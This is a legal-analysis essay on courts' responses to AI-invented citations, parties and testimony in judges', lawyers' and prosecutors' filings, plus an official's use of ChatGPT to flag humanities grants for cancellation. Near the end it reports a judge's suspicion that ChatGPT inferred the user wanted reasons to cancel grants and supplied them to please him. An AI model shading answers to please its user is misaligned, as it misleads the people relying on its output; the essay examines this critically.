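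Now suppose that the invented case says a buyer who keeps goods too long loses the right to reject them. The parties argued about this rule, but it is real, and the appeal court easily finds genuine authority for it. If the judgment were automatically void, there would again have to be a new trial, and the next judge would have to apply the same rule. Tilhari would uphold the judgment, as he upheld the order in Vijayawada. The builder could fairly complain that its judge never read the real law, but the same law would still apply.

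In the last version, which is harder, the judge followed an invented Supreme Court ruling that four months is too long to wait before rejecting steel. Whether four months is reasonable depends on how the builder stored the steel and when the rust appeared. An appeal court that asks whether the judge applied the law correctly will find that four months could be too long, and may let the judgment stand. But the judge may never have weighed the facts about storage and rust, believing a higher court had settled the question. Automatic nullity works better here, because the invented ruling may have decided the case and an outcome test cannot detect that.

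A presumption would handle all three versions better than either rule. The court would assume that an invented authority affected the decision unless the party defending the judgment showed that it did not. The merchant could show this in the first version by pointing out that delivery was undisputed, and in the second by producing the real authority. In the third, the merchant would fail, and a different judge would reconsider whether four months was too long. Quebec's test also weighs the effect on the decision, but there the challenger has to persuade the court. A presumption is less simple than the Indian rule, and it would let stand a few judgments that a court ought to have reopened.

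The case for treating a decision as automatically and entirely void is much stronger when the state imposes a penalty or a tax. Voiding the order then hurts no innocent winner, because the body that loses the order also employed the person who made the mistake. This is true of Gadiya's penalty and the two tax orders, but not of the insolvency case in which the court announced the rule.

### Accurate but undisclosed use

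The rule covers fake material and does not make failure to disclose AI use a defect. The July judgment states that the rule has no bearing on the "rightful use of AI". The Vijayawada judge did not disclose that she had used an AI tool until the High Court asked, and neither the High Court nor the Supreme Court treated her silence as a separate fault. If her four citations had been real, the defendants would have had no reason to ask about AI and no ground for complaint under the rule.

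This fits poorly with the rest of the July judgment. The court insisted that people must keep complete control of judging at every stage, and spent several paragraphs on the danger that judges will get used to letting machines think for them. Yet the rule covers only invented citations, which are a by-product of that habit. It would not void a decision made entirely by a chatbot if the tribunal member then checked the citations, but it would void one that a member had spent weeks on if a single unchecked citation turned out to be invented. The chatbot's decision could be challenged only as improper delegation.

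A judge who discloses the tool, the questions and the answers, as Padilla did in Colombia, would still have the judgment voided for citing one invented case. The rule therefore gives judges a strong reason to check a model's output but no reason to tell the parties they used one. As research tools get better at citing real cases, the rule will void fewer decisions, even if judges leave more of the deciding to AI.

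## Judges' orders containing invented material in the United States and South Africa

On 23 July 2025 two US federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, withdrew rulings that contained invented material. The New Jersey judge issued a new opinion four weeks later. The Mississippi judge replaced his ruling with a corrected version almost at once, and in October 2026 an appeal court vacated a later order of his and took the case away from him. The United States has no equivalent of India's rule that a decision citing invented cases is void, so the appeal court applied the ordinary law of appeals.

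### The Mississippi order of July 2025

Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch challenges House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that blocked the law until he could hear fuller argument. He later issued a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

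Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, and Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, describe what the appeal judges found in the restraining order:

- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association.
- It listed two officials as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles.
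- It stated that the law had already led three universities to cancel DEI programmes, though the record contained no evidence of this.
- It quoted four phrases from the statute, among them "critical race theory", that are not in it.
- It cited sworn declarations from four people who "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist".

These errors are worse than the invented precedents in Quebec and India, some of which supported correct rules. Here the inventions concerned what the law prohibits and whom it had harmed. The question of harm matters because a judge may grant an emergency order only if the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer harm that the court could not repair later. According to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*, Wingate had cited "specific institutional impacts" of the law.

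### How the original left the docket

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors in a motion on 22 July. The court then removed the order from the public docket, the official list of everything filed in a case, and posted a corrected version. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that the new version was stamped as filed on 20 July, although Wingate had dated and signed it on 22 July. The appeal court called it backdated. Wingate says the docket recorded the replacement on 23 July. Both accounts can be true. Readers could see that the order had changed, but the court did not explain what it had changed.

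The state asked Wingate to restore the original order, marked as superseded, arguing that the appeal court would need a complete record, Mississippi Today reported. On 1 August he refused and called the errors clerical. He relied partly on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge correct clerical mistakes and oversights. The rule suits slips such as a wrong date or sum, where the text doesn't match what the judge decided. A misnamed party might qualify. Declarations that nobody made are much harder to fit under the rule, because deleting them removes evidence the order had cited.

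The original order remained publicly available because the state's lawyers attached a copy to a later motion. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, said the court was "grateful" and "lucky" that they had. Wingate has pointed to the same exhibit to show that nothing was lost. He is right that nobody destroyed the order, and the clerk's office also kept a copy under its retention rules. But public access depended on the losing side's diligence. A tamper-evident record, which reveals any later change, would have made that unnecessary.

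### What Wingate said about the clerk and Perplexity

At first Wingate would not explain how the errors arose. Ben Cooper, a University of Mississippi law professor who studies AI, told Mississippi Today that it might be virtually impossible to know whether the judge's staff had used AI.

The answer came after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate and to Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge, on 6 October 2025. In the letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) asked which AI tools and versions Neals's staff had used, exactly how they had used them, who had checked the draft, and why the original ruling had disappeared from the public record. Nobody in the Mississippi litigation had obtained answers of this kind.

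Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket. He said drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including citation checks, but this one reached the docket before any of them. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight" and explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the legal reasoning or the result.

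The letter establishes that someone used AI, which LaPaglia never proved in California, but not who decided to block the law. Wingate did not say whether he had read the draft before it went out, or whether he had already made up his mind when the clerk wrote it. If he had done neither, this would be a clearer example of improper delegation than the Quebec award, where the arbitrator at least says that he reached his own view first. If he had already decided, the clerk did a routine drafting task badly.

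Wingate's explanation also does not cover the corrected order, which was meant to remove errors. That version still cited Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, a nonexistent case attributed to the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, and dated 1974. Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate did not mention it in his letter three months later. He also did not describe the corrected order as a draft posted by mistake.

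He has since required a second clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. Staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed Cousins, but to catch the invented plaintiffs and the phrases that do not appear in the statute, somebody has to compare the draft with the case file and the statute itself.

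### What the Fifth Circuit decided

The state appealed the preliminary injunction. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the appeal judges heard argument on 31 August 2026 and that the state's attorney general wanted a new judge. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* describes one judge asking why the panel should leave the order intact, and whether it could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate. The second question amounts to a materiality test with the burden on whoever defends the order, unlike Quebec's, but it was asked at a hearing and is not a ruling.

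The Fifth Circuit ruled on 22 October, in an opinion written by Smith and joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt. They found "extraordinarily grave errors", and Robinson groups their reasons into three categories: the fabricated parties, facts and quotations in the restraining order; the nonexistent case in the corrected order; and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Smith called Wingate's orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications".

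Challengers elsewhere should be careful about using this as a precedent. The inventions listed above were in the restraining order, but the panel vacated the later injunction. An appeal court can vacate an injunction because the judge misapplied the law, so the misread precedents might have been enough on their own. The fabrications plainly influenced the majority, but it would be a stretch to conclude that invented material in one order is grounds for vacating the next. Robinson's list of reasons also does not include the failure to tell the parties about Perplexity.

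The fabrications probably contributed more to Wingate's removal from the case. The Fifth Circuit calls reassignment an extraordinary power and seldom uses it. It has two tests for reassignment, and the majority found that both were met. The stricter test considers whether the original judge would struggle to put aside views the appeals court has rejected, whether reassignment would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether it would waste too much work. The more lenient test asks only whether an objective observer might reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality. On either test, Wingate's removal of the original order and refusal to restore it look at least as damaging as the errors themselves, since an observer could more easily forgive a clerk's bad draft.

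Smith also suggested a motive, writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the governing law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". What is known about Perplexity does not support that motive. An unchecked AI draft is enough to explain the invented witnesses, and the misread precedents are at most ambiguous evidence of an agenda.

Judge Catharina Haynes, the third member of the panel, joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and orders the change of judge. She did not adopt the majority's account of the errors, its criticism of Wingate, or its ten pages of instruction to the next judge on how to read House Bill 1193. In her three-sentence concurrence, she wrote that the proceedings on remand should not leave teachers forbidden to teach students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal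 law against discrimination at work.

The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, so the plaintiffs have lost their protection after errors that Wingate attributed to his staff. As of late October, the plaintiffs could still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

The opinion imposes no sanction. Robinson contrasts this with lawyers, who risk fines and referral to their bar for filing fabricated citations. The contrast is fair, but the difference is partly procedural. An appeals court reviews orders, while complaints about a federal judge's conduct go first to the chief judge of the circuit, and only Congress can remove a judge from office. Wingate told Grassley that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not say what it was.

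### The New Jersey opinion that its author withdrew

Neals was handling In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation, a case brought by investors against a pharmaceutical company. His opinion of 30 June 2025 attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to earlier judgments that do not contain them, and said judges had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed.

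The defendants' lawyers listed these errors in a letter on 22 July and attached the opinion. The next day Neals announced that he had entered the opinion in error, and he had it removed from the docket. On 19 August he issued a new opinion denying the defendants' motion to dismiss the case.

Neals (2025) told Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. The intern therefore hid the AI use from the judge as well as the parties. Neals had previously told staff orally that generative AI was banned, and he has now put the ban in writing. As in Mississippi, an early draft had reached the docket before the usual checks.

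Grassley was wrong to complain that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Footnote 13 records that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it, but not that the draft contained false quotations or that ChatGPT had anything to do with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also says both judges conceded that their staff used AI to draft the rulings, but Neals had conceded only that it was used for research.

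Neals fared much better than Wingate, and partly deserved to. He abandoned the whole opinion and took four weeks over the next one, while Wingate patched his in a day or so and left a fictitious case in it. Procedure also helped Neals. A party can appeal immediately against a preliminary injunction, but a defendant usually has to wait until the end of the case to challenge a refusal to dismiss it, so no appeal court had an early occasion to examine what Neals had done. Like Wingate, he had removed a flawed ruling from public view, and in both cases the opposing lawyers had kept a copy on file.

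### FJL v. TGO: errors without a finding about AI

Both American judges admitted that their staff had used AI. A South African court in Johannesburg decided FJL v. TGO on 31 July 2026. Eleven errors in that case led to a warning and a referral, but the court made no finding that anyone had used AI.

A court can do this because proving an error takes different evidence from proving what caused it. To find that AI produced the error, a court needs an admission, a trace such as the chatbot's message in Richeri's judgment, or an inference like the one Justice Sheehan drew in Quebec. The type of error matters more to that inference than the number of errors, because people seldom invent a case.

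The Fifth Circuit was little better able than the Johannesburg court to find out what had happened. It relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose, which he gave because a senator had asked. Without it, the panel would have known the text was false and strongly suspected AI. It could still have vacated the injunction, since none of its reported reasons depends on AI having caused the errors.

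The consequences also differ in what they address. A warning or a referral is directed at the people responsible and does not alter the decision, which remains subject to the ordinary rules of appeal or review. The Fifth Circuit dealt with the order and with who should hear the case next, but did not address discipline. Neals withdrew his own ruling, so no higher court had to intervene. None of the three outcomes depended on whether AI use had been hidden. A court must establish that someone used AI before penalising them for hiding it, but it can act on careless work whatever the cause.

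### Guidance for US federal judges

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. It has not published the document. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, summarised it in a letter to Grassley:

- Judges and staff should not delegate core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases.
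- They should use extreme caution if AI helps them with novel legal questions.
- They should review and independently verify everything that AI produces, and they remain accountable for it.
- They should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.
- Courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

Under this guidance, Wingate's clerk could use Perplexity to summarise a docket, and the fault was in not checking the result. The advice on disclosure gives litigants almost nothing to rely on, because a judge can comply by considering whether to tell the parties and deciding not to. Colombia, by comparison, requires disclosure.

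The guidance is still provisional. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report from September, quotes Judge Sidney Thomas, head of the judiciary's AI task force. The task force has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and may present further work within a year. Thomas also described uses that don't involve judging. The Ninth Circuit uses AI to convert handwritten filings into readable text, and three appeal courts, including the Fifth Circuit, use it to check whether filings meet formal requirements.

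Each of the 94 federal districts currently sets its own AI policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), and individual judges add their own. Neals bans generative AI for research and drafting, while the measures Wingate described to Grassley add checks without banning it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who is enthusiastic about AI, said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that "there are no standards right now." The interim guidance does offer some standards, but only as suggestions.

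Many judges already use AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which Rodriguez worked on, surveyed a random sample of federal judges, and 60% of those surveyed had used AI in their judicial work, according to Law360. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to respond, but even half that rate would mean hundreds of judges. Charlotin's database includes only a handful of American judges, so either most judges check what the tools give them or most of the errors have not come to light.

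The Administrative Office's summary mentions no consequence for an order that disregards the guidance. The annulment in Payalef's case did not stand, even though Chubut's directives were binding. An American litigant relying on voluntary guidance would have a weaker argument and would do better to challenge the errors in the order, as Mississippi did.

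## When lawyers' or litigants' use of AI undoes a case

The false material in Wingate's and Neals's orders came from their own staff, but far more often a lawyer or litigant files such material. A court can punish that person, and it can also end the case or undo a result, but it need not do both. In March 2026 three US appeal judges fined two lawyers $15,000 each and still ruled on their client's appeals. A month later a Kenyan judge cancelled his own judgment because a litigant had used AI to write pleadings, although nobody had found an invented citation in them.

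### What English courts expect of lawyers

The main English authority is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Ayinde had sued a London council for not housing him while it reviewed his homelessness case. His barrister wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to do this, and cited a 2020 ruling called El Gendi. The Act only permits it, and El Gendi does not exist. The reference number cited belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

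Dame Victoria Sharp, giving the court's judgment, held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. Courts can respond with public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Sharp thought that criticism alone would rarely be enough.

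A negligent lawyer can be ordered to pay the costs they caused the other side. Contempt, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it, so a lawyer who carelessly trusted a chatbot is unlikely to be in contempt. The court may also strike out the case, but it must consider the effect on the litigation and the need to deal with cases justly. Both would weigh against striking out a housing claim because of a barrister's mistake.

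### Whiting v. City of Athens

American courts handle such cases under their ordinary procedural rules and their general power to control proceedings. The Sixth Circuit's *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026) shows in detail how an appeal court uses both. Glenn Whiting had sued a Tennessee city over an incident at a fireworks show. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs of his lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. They ordered the lawyers to supply every case they had cited and explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. Irion and Egli refused, arguing among other things that the order was void because a clerk had signed it.

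Judge John Bush first applied Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which lets a court award the other side its fees and double costs if an appeal is frivolous. He held that an appeal can be frivolous because of how a lawyer argues it, even if a better lawyer could have found a respectable argument. Citing fake cases makes an appeal frivolous in this way, and a single fake citation can be enough for a sanction.

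Rule 38 does not allow fines, so Bush also used the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith. This means that the case was meritless, the lawyer knew or had reason to know it, and the motive was improper. Bush inferred an improper motive from the attempt to win with invented authorities what the law would not give. That inference is weak when a lawyer believed the chatbot and did not know the authorities were invented. It was easier to draw here because Irion and Egli would not explain themselves. A lawyer who admits the mistake at once could fairly argue that Whiting does not fit their case.

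LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations. They did not need to, because lawyers must read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

### How penalties have grown

Besides the fines, Irion and Egli must pay the city's legal fees for all three appeals and double costs, and the chief judge will consider disciplinary proceedings. Bush explained that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". The judge in Mata v. Avianca imposed a single $5,000 fine in 2023.

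Courts have also imposed other kinds of penalties. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because their conduct called for "more than a fine and reprimand". In April 2026 Alabama's highest court barred a lawyer from filing anything there unless another lawyer also signs it.

Fines have not risen steadily. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for discipline over a brief in a murder appeal that contained invented witnesses and police testimony (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). Inventing testimony is arguably worse than inventing a precedent. Aarons had given ChatGPT a transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary". The heavier fine in Whiting reflects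 the lawyers' defiance and earlier misconduct as well as the fake citations.

### A Georgia order that nobody could review

In many American courts, the winning side's lawyer drafts the order and the judge signs it. Invented citations can therefore move from a brief into a ruling.

Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in Georgia in 2022, notifying her only by publishing a notice, which the law allows if a spouse cannot be found. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both in an earlier filing, and she appeared to have written the order.

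In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Shahid argued that the trial court's order was void. Judge Watkins of the Court of Appeals of Georgia vacated it on a narrower ground. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, appeal judges normally presume that the trial court followed the law. Watkins held that the invented cases cited in the order rebutted this presumption. Because the defect was apparent on the face of the order, the appeal judges could not meaningfully review the merits, so they sent the case back for a new hearing.

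This differs from both India's automatic nullity and a materiality test. Watkins asked whether an appeal court could tell if the decision was right, not whether the invented cases had affected the outcome or whether real Georgia law supported the refusal. That reasoning helps challengers most when the record is thin, as Shahid's was. With a transcript, another panel might have upheld the order on real authorities, as Tilhari did in Andhra Pradesh.

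Shahid also did not have to prove that anyone had used AI. The judges did not determine "who (or what)" had put the cases in the order. They ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500, the maximum, partly because 11 of the 15 citations in her appeal brief were also fictitious or irrelevant.

Eleven days later, a trial judge elsewhere in the state issued the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. Another judge of the same court adopted a similar order in July 2026. These orders address the problem in Shahid's case, since a judge who signs a lawyer's draft relies on that lawyer's research.

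### An appeal dismissed in Alabama

Laurie Ibach and her brother Mark sued their uncle, Bruce Stewart, over changes to family trusts that cut them out. The trial court held that they had sued too late. According to the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* (2026), the opening brief their lawyer, W. Perry Hall, filed on appeal cited nonexistent cases and contained invented quotations, which Bruce's lawyers listed in their reply. Hall then apologised in a footnote for misquoting two articles after using an AI tool for the first time. He promised that "the mistake will not recur", but his next sentence cited two more nonexistent cases.

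Hall admitted misusing AI at a hearing in February 2026 and sent Stewart's lawyers $17,200 to cover the expense. The lawyer who had represented the family at trial asked to file new briefs, but the court refused. Justice McCool wrote that new briefs would give the appellants a second chance at Stewart's expense. The court dismissed the appeal both because Hall's briefs left it with nothing to review and as a sanction for "particularly egregious" conduct.

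The justices disagreed about whether the clients should lose their appeal because of their lawyer's conduct. Justice Cook accepted the dismissal only because Hall had repeated the offence after apologising, and wrote that courts should generally punish the lawyer instead. Justice Sellers would not have dismissed the appeal. He reasoned that a lawyer acts as the client's agent, and he could not imagine that Ibach and her brother had authorised fake citations. He would have decided the appeal on its merits and upheld the trial court's ruling because he found no legal error in it.

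The siblings would have lost under either approach, but Sellers would have given them a decision on their claim. None of Hall's penalties compensates them. They could sue him for negligence, but they would generally have to show that their case would otherwise have succeeded, and Sellers's opinion suggests that it would not have.

### Who bears the loss when the client is innocent

The usual argument for holding clients to their lawyers' mistakes is that the opponent is innocent too and should not have to fight the same appeal twice. Stewart had already waited through one round of briefs. But Hall had paid for the work his fake citations caused, and the court could have ordered him to pay for another round as well. Stewart would then have faced a delay, and the siblings would have had a real appeal. The case for a second chance is strong when the clients knew nothing and the lawyer can pay,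 and weaker when the client helped prepare the filing.

Other courts have responded in different ways. The Sixth Circuit had no evidence that Whiting had taken part, so it did not punish him. In New Mexico, Aarons's client, Oscar Sandoval, is serving a life sentence, and his appeal continues with a public defender. Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to effective counsel on a first appeal, so dismissing his case over his lawyer's brief would have been very hard to defend. In June 2026 Oregon's highest court dismissed a petition over false AI-generated citations and struck out a response in a separate case (Buckley, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, 2026). That month a Michigan patient suing a hospital failed to win a new trial, and the court ordered the patient's lawyer to pay damages for citing hallucinated precedent (Bloomberg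 Law, *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court*, 2026).

People who represent themselves have no lawyer to blame. They account for 64% of the entries in Lee's British tracker, while lawyers account for 18%. Courts cannot refer these litigants to a regulator, and many could not pay a large costs order. Losing the case may therefore be the only effective penalty, although it falls on the people least able to check a citation.

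### The Kenyan judgment set aside over AI drafting

Nayan Savla, who represented himself, sued Kenya's Commission on Administrative Justice, the national ombudsman, over its handling of his complaints. The commission had not filed a response when Justice John Chigiti ruled in Savla's favour on 23 December 2025 and ordered it to report on the status of every complaint.

In March 2026 the commission asked Chigiti to set the judgment aside. It said it had never received Savla's amended claim, so the judge had condemned it unheard, and it alleged that Savla had generated his pleadings with AI. Savla replied that he had emailed the amended claim to the commission's official addresses on 4 December. He said he had used "ordinary digital tools", including legal research tools, but had reviewed every document himself, and that the commission had not identified any false citations.

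On 16 April, Chigiti set aside the judgment (High Court of Kenya, 2026). He first considered whether the law allows people to draft pleadings with AI. Kenya's Civil Procedure Rules govern the form and content of pleadings but do not mention AI, and Chigiti concluded that using it to draft them is unlawful until the rules or legislation provide for it. But the rules he quoted concern the finished document, such as numbered paragraphs and a brief summary of the facts, and he did not identify any that Savla's pleadings broke.

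Another judge, Bahati Mwamuye, had struck out a different application by Savla in March. He also objected to machine-generated documents, but Capital FM (2026) reports that the documents themselves were defective, because the application lacked a notice that the rules require and its supporting affidavit was in the wrong form.

Chigiti also thought that AI gave Savla an unfair advantage. This is hard to accept. The commission has its own lawyers, and it filed nothing before the judgment, so better drafting cannot have helped Savla out-argue it.

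Chigiti's more serious point was that the court could not tell which tools Savla had used, what he had typed into them or which passages they had produced. The Esquel appeal judges made a similar complaint about Richeri's reasons, but Richeri was a judge. A judge has to reach the decision personally, and readers need to know that the reasons are the judge's own. A litigant only has to put forward facts and arguments, take responsibility for them and let the other side answer. Courts do not ask who first drafted a litigant's claim as long as the litigant swears that the facts are true. Chigiti replied that Savla could not vouch for his own documents without becoming a judge in his own case, but every litigant who swears an affidavit vouches for its contents.

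### Whether the defect was the use of AI or the silence about it

The defect in Savla's case was his use of AI, and his silence about it only delayed the result. Chigiti did write that Savla should have disclosed his use of AI at the outset and had intentionally misled the court, and *Court's rejection of AI filings divides lawyers* (Muthoni, 2026) reports the ruling as a decision about concealment. But no rule required disclosure, and Chigiti added that he would have struck out the case if Savla had told him. Disclosure would therefore have ended the claim before Savla obtained the judgment he later lost.

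The evidence of AI use was also thin. Savla had admitted using digital tools, which Chigiti described as "unknown tools or artificial intelligence". The commission had no other proof, so a litigant who had denied everything might have kept the judgment.

The American cases that Chigiti quoted do not support penalising accurate pleadings. Park v. Kim, which he attributed to a New York trial court, is an appeal decision about a lawyer who cited a nonexistent case. Another ruling he quoted allows sanctions under a court's inherent power only if someone knowingly submitted, or failed to correct, something false, but he identified no false statement by Savla.

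Kenyan law lets a judge review their own judgment because of new evidence, an obvious error or another sufficient reason. Chigiti set out these grounds but did not say which one applied or decide whether the commission had received the amended claim. If it had not, he could have set the judgment aside on the ordinary ground that both sides must be heard, without mentioning AI. If it had, missing the deadline was the commission's own fault.

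Chigiti struck out Savla's remaining application with costs and barred him from filing machine-generated pleadings in any court until Kenyan law allows them. He did not say what should happen to the original claim.

Kenyan lawyers were divided. Muthoni quotes Ahmednasir Abdullahi, who called the decision absurd and compared AI to a typewriter. Miguna Miguna supported it, likening AI drafting to academic ghostwriting and arguing that unequal access to the best tools is unfair. The argument about unequal access would apply at least as well to expensive lawyers. Nation's *Judge throws out case after man drafts court papers using AI* reports that Savla had told Mwamuye he had limited resources for a long legal battle.

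The most thorough criticism is *When the Drafter is Algorithmic*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. It argues that Chigiti confused the standard that pleadings must meet with the method of writing them, and that AI can help people who cannot afford a lawyer. It considers Savla's failure to disclose a better basis for criticism, and notes that Kenya's draft directions on AI would require self-represented litigants to file a disclosure statement. Such a rule would be reasonable for future cases, but it would not justify taking a judgment away from someone who broke no rule when he filed.

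Another Kenyan judge, Kizito Magare, had dismissed a case in July 2025 because the lawyer's citations were fictitious. His approach applies to material that can mislead a court. Under Chigiti's approach, any judgment won with AI-drafted pleadings could be at risk, even if the pleadings were entirely accurate.

### The Nevada County prosecutors

False material in a prosecutor's filing may harm the defendant. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports that prosecutors in this California county filed documents containing falsehoods in four cases over two months in late 2025, after using generative AI to write or proofread them. One case concerned a man's petition for release from jail.

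A lower court had declined to consider sanctions against the district attorney, Jesse Wilson. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court overturned that ruling and asked the appeal court to consider a deeper investigation, including whether the errors had affected any cases. In August, in the latest step on public record, the appeal court appointed a judge to investigate and consider sanctions. No court is known to have undone a result because of the errors.

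Days before the appointment, Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who had handled three of the four cases, filed a sworn declaration saying that her supervisor had urged staff to use AI without any policy or training, and had refused to let her report the mistakes immediately to the court and the defence. Wilson's office did not immediately respond to Johnson's questions. If Maxwell's account is right, the delay may matter more than the original errors, because a defendant cannot challenge a false filing without knowing about it. The judge will also have trouble establishing what caused the errors, since Maxwell says she cannot be certain which were her own.

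### Whether opponents must check each other's citations

Opponents exposed most of the errors in these cases. Whiting's judges began their inquiry because of a footnote in the city's brief, and Shahid found the two fake cases in the order in her own case. In the Alabama case, Justice Mendheim called opposing counsel "the first gatekeeper", but he was describing what happens in practice, and the court did not require opposing counsel to check. Stewart's lawyers had argued that they should not have to answer cases that do not exist. In England, Sharp put the duty to check on lawyers who use AI for research or rely on research that others did with it.

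A legal duty to check everything would be unfair to parties who cannot afford it. The $17,200 that Hall paid was the estimated cost of responding to his false authorities. A self-represented opponent might have neither the money nor access to the databases. But a competent lawyer normally reads the main cases against the client to answer them, and one who doesn't may lose needlessly. Shahid would probably have lost her appeal if she had not looked up the two citations, just as a party to an English arbitration can lose by not objecting in time.

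A narrower duty would be easier to justify. A lawyer who discovers a fake citation should have to report it promptly and should not be able to save it for an appeal. This would protect the court without requiring anyone to verify an opponent's work, and it would remove the incentive to stay silent that India's rule creates.

Opposing lawyers can't be relied on to catch a mistake they are also making. In a federal case in Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) reports that the judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue. Removal does not decide who wins, but clients on both sides have to find and pay for new lawyers. The judge also has to do the checking, as the Sixth Circuit's judges did when they looked up every citation in Whiting's briefs.

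## Government decisions made with AI: the US humanities grants and a British prosecution

When officials use AI to make a decision, it can take effect before anyone outside the government examines it, whereas a prosecutor who files an AI-written brief still has to persuade a judge. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, writers and institutions received letters cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. The letters did not mention that an official had asked ChatGPT which grants to flag. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, declared the cancellations unlawful and without legal effect.

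### The prompt and the list

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other things. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated how much each one involved these subjects, marking some "not applicable". In March two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, and had no experience in government or managing grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

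Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had marked "not applicable". According to McMahon (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond "factually in less than 120 characters", beginning with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The part of the spreadsheet that McMahon cites for this exercise has 1,162 rows.

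The prompt made a yes very likely, because "at all" let even the faintest connection count and the 120-character limit left no room to weigh one consideration against another. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum's new exhibition because it was meant to be "inclusive", and an edition of ancient Roman laws because it would help people understand Roman history. It also flagged a study of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, with an explanation that had nothing to do with diversity. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but ChatGPT did sometimes answer no, and the wording of the prompt is enough to explain most of the results.

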